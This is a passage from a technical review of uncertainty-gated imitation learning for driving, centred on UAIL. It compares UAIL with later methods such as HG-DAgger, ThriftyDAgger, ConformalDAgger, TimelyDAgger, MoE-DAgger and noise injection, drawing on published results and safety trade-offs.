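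That does not follow from such a small group. Even a paired test with 12 people has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Drivers also split into two groups in their opinions of UAIL, which a comparison of averages cannot show. If half found it the easiest and half the hardest, its average rank would be 2, the same as if everyone had ranked it second.

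Cui and colleagues acknowledge the split and call the study a pilot. They propose accounting for people's experience with driving and video games, and for their locus of control, meaning how far they feel in charge of what happens to them. Tiredness would be worth measuring too, because Codevilla and colleagues noted that driving with strong injected noise was "quite exhausting". Ten minutes may be too short for tiredness to show.

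### Safer collection and a safer driver

Cui and colleagues call UAIL safer in the sense that people had fewer infractions while collecting data with it. The infraction rate was about 30 percent lower than with either random mixing or noise injection, which would matter for collecting data on real roads. But those two methods used settings close to the most the drivers could handle. Gentler settings would probably have caused fewer infractions, though the data might have been less useful. Cui and colleagues also do not report how much of the time the human drove under UAIL. If it was much more than the 60 percent under random mixing, the lower rate may reflect more human driving. They do not say whether the rate is a percentage of frames, runs or something else.

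The finished network has no human to take over, so fewer infractions during data collection do not necessarily mean that it drives more safely. Its success rate does not settle the question either. Codevilla and colleagues explained in 2019 that the simulator's original benchmark counts a run as a success if the car reaches its destination, even if it hits something on the way. The junction tests may well use the same rule.

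The distance between infractions is a more direct measure, and UAIL did better on it than random mixing and noise injection in both towns. Cui and colleagues warn that this measure can still be misleading, because a network that has not learned to turn may avoid the situations in which infractions happen. In the original tests by Codevilla and colleagues, a network without route commands drove 5.76 km between infractions in Town 1, against 2.34 km for the network with commands, but it reached its destination in only 20 percent of runs. The same avoidance may explain why the network trained on only the starter set, which had the lowest success rate, drove further between infractions in Town 2 than the network trained with noise injection.

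Of the three new datasets, UAIL's produced the best driver on both measures. In the new town, that driver still had an infraction about every 630 metres. All the tests were in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody and people may take over differently than they would in a real car.

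## What later work shows about when a learner should ask for help

UAIL is robot-gated, meaning that the learner's own signals determine when the expert takes over. *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017), published two years before UAIL, also used Monte Carlo dropout, but its rule compares the dropout outputs with the action the expert would take. If enough outputs fall within a set distance of that action, the network's average action controls the machine. Otherwise the expert's action does. In tests with a simulated runner and a simulated car, the learner and expert together earned about as much reward during data collection as the expert alone.

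This comparison catches mistakes that all the dropout samples share, which UAIL's score misses. If every sample steers straight ahead while the expert steers firmly left, DropoutDAgger finds no sample near the expert's action and gives the expert control. The comparison requires an expert action at every step. UAIL's score doesn't use that action, but UAIL records it at every frame anyway, so Cui and colleagues could have added the check without giving their drivers more to do. With human drivers, however, the check would depend on how they turn a wheel that isn't controlling the car.

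EnsembleDAgger, from the same three researchers, replaces dropout with several separately trained networks and lets the learner act only where their outputs vary little. *HG-DAgger*, by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, leaves the decision to the human. Both methods appeared at robotics conferences in 2019, the same year as UAIL. In HG-DAgger's tests on a real car, the driver took over by turning the wheel and kept control until pressing a button. Only actions from these takeovers enter the dataset, so it contains no guesses from a driver whose steering had no effect on the car. The resulting networks needed fewer labels than those from DAgger or behavior cloning and drove more like a human. But somebody has to watch the whole time, and Kelly and colleagues warn against using the method where a person cannot quickly spot danger and react to it.

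They also recorded how much an ensemble disagreed at each moment a human took over, and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a danger threshold. They used the threshold only to assess the finished network, but the same procedure could set UAIL's takeover threshold from drivers' behavior.

### Does uncertainty pick the right moments?

Haoyuan Cai, Zhenghao Peng and Bolei Zhou compared several triggers for requesting help in a driving simulator in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. In one run, the car ahead suddenly turned right, and the expert judged a takeover necessary, but disagreement within an ensemble of networks stayed below its threshold. In another, disagreement triggered a request for help on a curve that the learner was skilled enough to take safely. Disagreement measures how much the networks' proposed actions differ,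 which doesn't reliably show whether those actions are safe.

The success rates matter more than the two runs, which are only illustrations. Each method had a budget of 2,000 steps involving the expert, and the results below are averages over five random seeds. ThriftyDAgger, from 2021, asks for help when an ensemble flags a state as unfamiliar or a second network flags it as risky.

| Method | Trigger for a takeover | Expert actions recorded | Total steps | Success |
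|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | none | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 |
| HG-DAgger | expert's judgement | 900 | 2,000 | 0.61 |
| EnsembleDAgger | disagreement | 2,000 | 3,600 | 0.60 |
| ThriftyDAgger | disagreement or risk | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.58 |
| Adaptive Intervention Mechanism | learned trigger | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.82 |

The expert succeeded 84 percent of the time. HG-DAgger recorded fewer than half as many expert actions as the two uncertainty-based methods, because the time the expert spends watching also counts towards its budget. It still did about as well as they did, so its takeovers seem to have produced more useful data per action.

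The learned trigger is a second network that assigns a value to each combination of state and action. In every state where the expert has acted, the training target is −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the learner's current action if the two differ by more than a set amount. A high value predicts a disagreement with the expert, even when the learner shows no uncertainty. Another part of the training passes high values back to the states that lead up to a disagreement, so the learner can ask for help before it makes the mistake. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions receive the +1 target, and the values fall.

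The learner asks for help when the value exceeds the 95th percentile of values from its own past driving. It takes back control once its action is close to the expert's. Using a separate rule for taking back control should reduce the rapid switching that UAIL's single threshold allows.

When Cai, Peng and Zhou removed the part of their method that looks ahead, its success rate fell from 0.82 to 0.57, no better than that of the uncertainty-based methods. Learning where the expert disagrees was therefore not enough on its own. UAIL's score is not trained to look ahead, although it tended to rise before infractions in UAIL's own tests.

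All the experts in these experiments were neural networks. During the first two runs, which provide the trigger's initial training data, the simulated expert took over whenever its action differed enough from the learner's. The trigger then learned to predict when that rule would apply. Human drivers may take over for other reasons, such as unease about the car's speed, and their takeovers could be harder to predict. The tests did not include UAIL's score or any other score based on dropout.

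Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, correct the uncertainty estimate while the robot is working. They cite UAIL among methods that estimate uncertainty from the training data and do not adjust the estimate when the expert responds. Their algorithm, ConformalDAgger, draws an interval around each predicted action and asks for help when the interval becomes wide. Whenever the expert acts, the algorithm widens the interval if the expert's action lies outside it and narrows it otherwise. For a target of 90 percent coverage, each widening is nine times as large as each narrowing. In the long run, the intervals contain the expert's action 90 percent of the time, whatever the data look like, but a single drive may be too short for this guarantee to mean much.

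In a simulated task, a robot had to place a cup, and the expert switched to a new target position partway through the experiment. The expert's share of the steps immediately rose from about 20 to 60 percent with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30 percent with EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger also learned the new target faster. When the expert's target stayed the same and only the robot's starting position changed, the two methods performed about equally. A car entering a new town is more like this second case, so recalibration might help UAIL less than the first result suggests. It could still help with differences in style between drivers, since UAIL's experiment had twelve drivers.

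### Is the earliest takeover the best?

UAIL is designed to bring in the human as soon as uncertainty is high, before an infraction can happen. The drawer experiment in *TimelyDAgger* suggests that this can be too early for learning, since waiting until step 80 nearly doubled success after retraining. The robot had to open a drawer and then grasp an object, and only the grasp differed from the original training. An expert who takes over at the start uses many actions to open the drawer, so the fixed budget of expert actions covers fewer grasps.

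If a person takes over late, the recording starts after the robot has gone wrong, so it may not show how to do the difficult step properly. Zhixuan Zhao and colleagues saw this when a real robot had to plug in a cable. People who stepped in late had to realign the connector and try again, so they recorded repairs instead of the clean insertions the robot needed to learn from.

Their simulated tests also suggest that waiting for visible trouble before the expert takes over can be worse than having the expert demonstrate the whole task. They approximated human-gated takeovers with a rule that called the expert in response to failure. With the same number of expert actions, retraining on these takeovers led to lower success than retraining on complete demonstrations in 12 of 15 combinations of task and robot model.

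TimelyDAgger adjusts its threshold based on the expert's first few actions after each takeover. It lowers the threshold if the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, because the request probably came too late. It raises the threshold if the robot would have done much the same as the expert, because the request probably came too early. This method had the highest success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations. UAIL could use the same feedback, since it records the human's action and can compute the network's.

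The timing result doesn't transfer directly to driving. In these experiments, the expert kept control until the end of the episode, so an early takeover used up a large part of the budget, whereas UAIL returns control as soon as its total score falls, and an unnecessary takeover may last only a few frames. The simulated experts were also scripts, and the study assumed that they could finish the task from any state in which they took over, so waiting until step 80 carried no penalty. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, and a driver who takes over too late may be unable to avoid a crash.

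A car may therefore learn the most from a takeover that comes too late to be safe. UAIL's early takeovers probably reduce infractions but miss some useful recoveries. Cui and colleagues did not test different takeover times, so the size of that loss is unknown.

### Which signals trigger requests now

Recent methods use different signals to decide when to ask for help. TimelyDAgger compares the robot model's internal features with those from successful demonstrations and asks for help when they differ too much. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, October 2026) uses task progress instead of the policy's uncertainty. A separate vision-language model estimates this progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot asks for help if the estimate drops steadily over 75 steps, for instance because the robot has dropped an object, or if it shows no upward trend over 225 steps.

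Li and colleagues tested this on four real-robot tasks with human teleoperators. After two rounds of corrections, average success rose from 49 to 64 percent, compared with 53 percent for ThriftyDAgger and 55 percent for a method based on the uncertainty of a diffusion policy. With only 20 runs per task, leads of this size could be due to chance. An outside observer has the advantage of not sharing the policy's mistakes, but this one reacts only after something has gone wrong, which Li and colleagues say limits its use in high-risk settings. A driving version would also need to distinguish a stuck car from one waiting at a red light.

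Uncertainty can also be high for harmless reasons, as *MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed. In the paper's task, a robot arm pushes a cube along a shelf in five phases, from approaching the shelf to returning to its home position. Its network has a separate output head for each phase, and a router weights the heads. When the robot moves normally from one phase to the next, two heads briefly share the weight, which raises the entropy of the weights. Suppose two heads have a weight of 0.475 each and the other three share the remaining 0.05. The entropy is the same whether the two heads belong to neighbouring phases, as in a normal transition, or to the first and last phases, which suggests that the robot is confused.

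MoE-DAgger therefore ignores high entropy during a transition to the next phase, provided the transition finishes within 1.5 seconds. It asks for help if high entropy persists at other times, if a transition takes too long, or if the router keeps returning to an earlier phase. Heo and colleagues gave each method about two minutes of human control per task and ran each retrained policy 50 times:

| Trigger | Success, lower shelf | Success, upper shelf |
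|---|---|---|
| Random moments, matched by phase | 62% | 60% |
| Router entropy alone | 62% | 52% |
| Human's judgement | 72% | 68% |
| Disagreement between successive predictions | 82% | 72% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 84% | 68% |
| MoE-DAgger | 84% | 78% |

Asking for help based on entropy alone worked no better than asking at random times. But asking based on disagreement about the action did nearly as well as the full method, without needing phase labels, and at least as well as relying on human judgement. This result is more favourable to uncertainty than Cai, Peng and Zhou's driving tests, and it comes from a real robot with human corrections. Each method collected only one dataset per task, so differences of a few points mean little.

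UAIL measures disagreement about actions, so it is closer to the better-performing signals. But one part of its score reacts to changes between frames, and its median was clearly higher for right turns than for following the road. It may therefore trigger a request for human help at the start of ordinary turns, much as router entropy does at ordinary phase changes.

### Does the learner need to ask at all?

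All these methods use signs of trouble in the learner to decide which data to collect. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, show that a much simpler procedure can be enough. They record some demonstrations normally and others with random noise added to the expert's commands. The noise has a fixed strength, whereas DART keeps adjusting its noise to the learner's errors. They store the commands the expert intended, not the noisy ones, and then train the policy once without consulting the expert again.

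Suppose half the demonstrations are noisy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the total squared error over a run of T steps is then at most

constant × T × (error on the demonstrations) / σ²,

where σ is the strength of the noise. The bound grows in proportion to T, while in the examples of Simchowitz and colleagues the error grows exponentially. It holds even for systems that are unstable without control, where ordinary recordings alone can fail whatever the policy.

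Noise works because it enters the system through the controls, as the learner's mistakes do. Where a small control error would push the machine far off course, the noise does too, and the recordings show how the expert corrects it. There is little data in directions where noise has little effect, but this does less harm because the learner's mistakes also have little effect there. The undisturbed recordings are needed because noise shifts the machine's average path. A policy trained only on noisy runs can keep an error that depends on the noise strength, however well it fits those runs.

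The proof assumes that the expert stabilizes the system, so that the effect of any disturbance decays exponentially while the expert is in control. The system's dynamics, the expert and the learned policy must also be smooth, and the noise must stay below a limit that depends on this smoothness. A good driver on an empty road may come close to meeting these conditions, but the smoothness assumption rules out abrupt events such as a collision or a bump against the kerb. The theory also assumes that the expert reacts only to the current state, while human drivers remember what they saw a few seconds ago.

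Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with trained policies as experts. On a running robot, sufficiently strong noise did about as well as DAgger and DART. On a humanoid, it was more reliable than either. Stronger noise helped up to a point. Storing the noisy commands as if the expert had intended them led to very poor results. These results show that a learner doesn't always need to question the expert repeatedly. They leave open how much repeated questions could help when combined with noise.

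The noise condition in Cui and colleagues' study was fairly similar. It nearly matched UAIL in the familiar town but fell behind in the new one. The theorem covers only conditions like those in the demonstrations, so its guarantee does not extend to a new town.

The main objection to noise in a real car is that it endangers the person teaching. A car that points five degrees off course for one second at 50 km/h moves about 1.2 metres sideways, and in Kelly and colleagues' tests, a car in the middle of its lane had only 75 centimetres on each side. Weaker noise is safer, but σ² is in the denominator of the bound, so halving the noise makes the guarantee four times weaker. Drivers in Cui and colleagues' simulator also had more infractions with noise than with UAIL.

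Noise may also change how people drive. Kelly and colleagues point out that pilots often overcorrect when an automatic system interferes with their controls. They are discussing shared control, but a driver whose wheel seems to pull at random could well overcorrect too. The recorded corrections would then be larger than the ones the network should learn. An expert that is a trained policy, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, does not have this problem.
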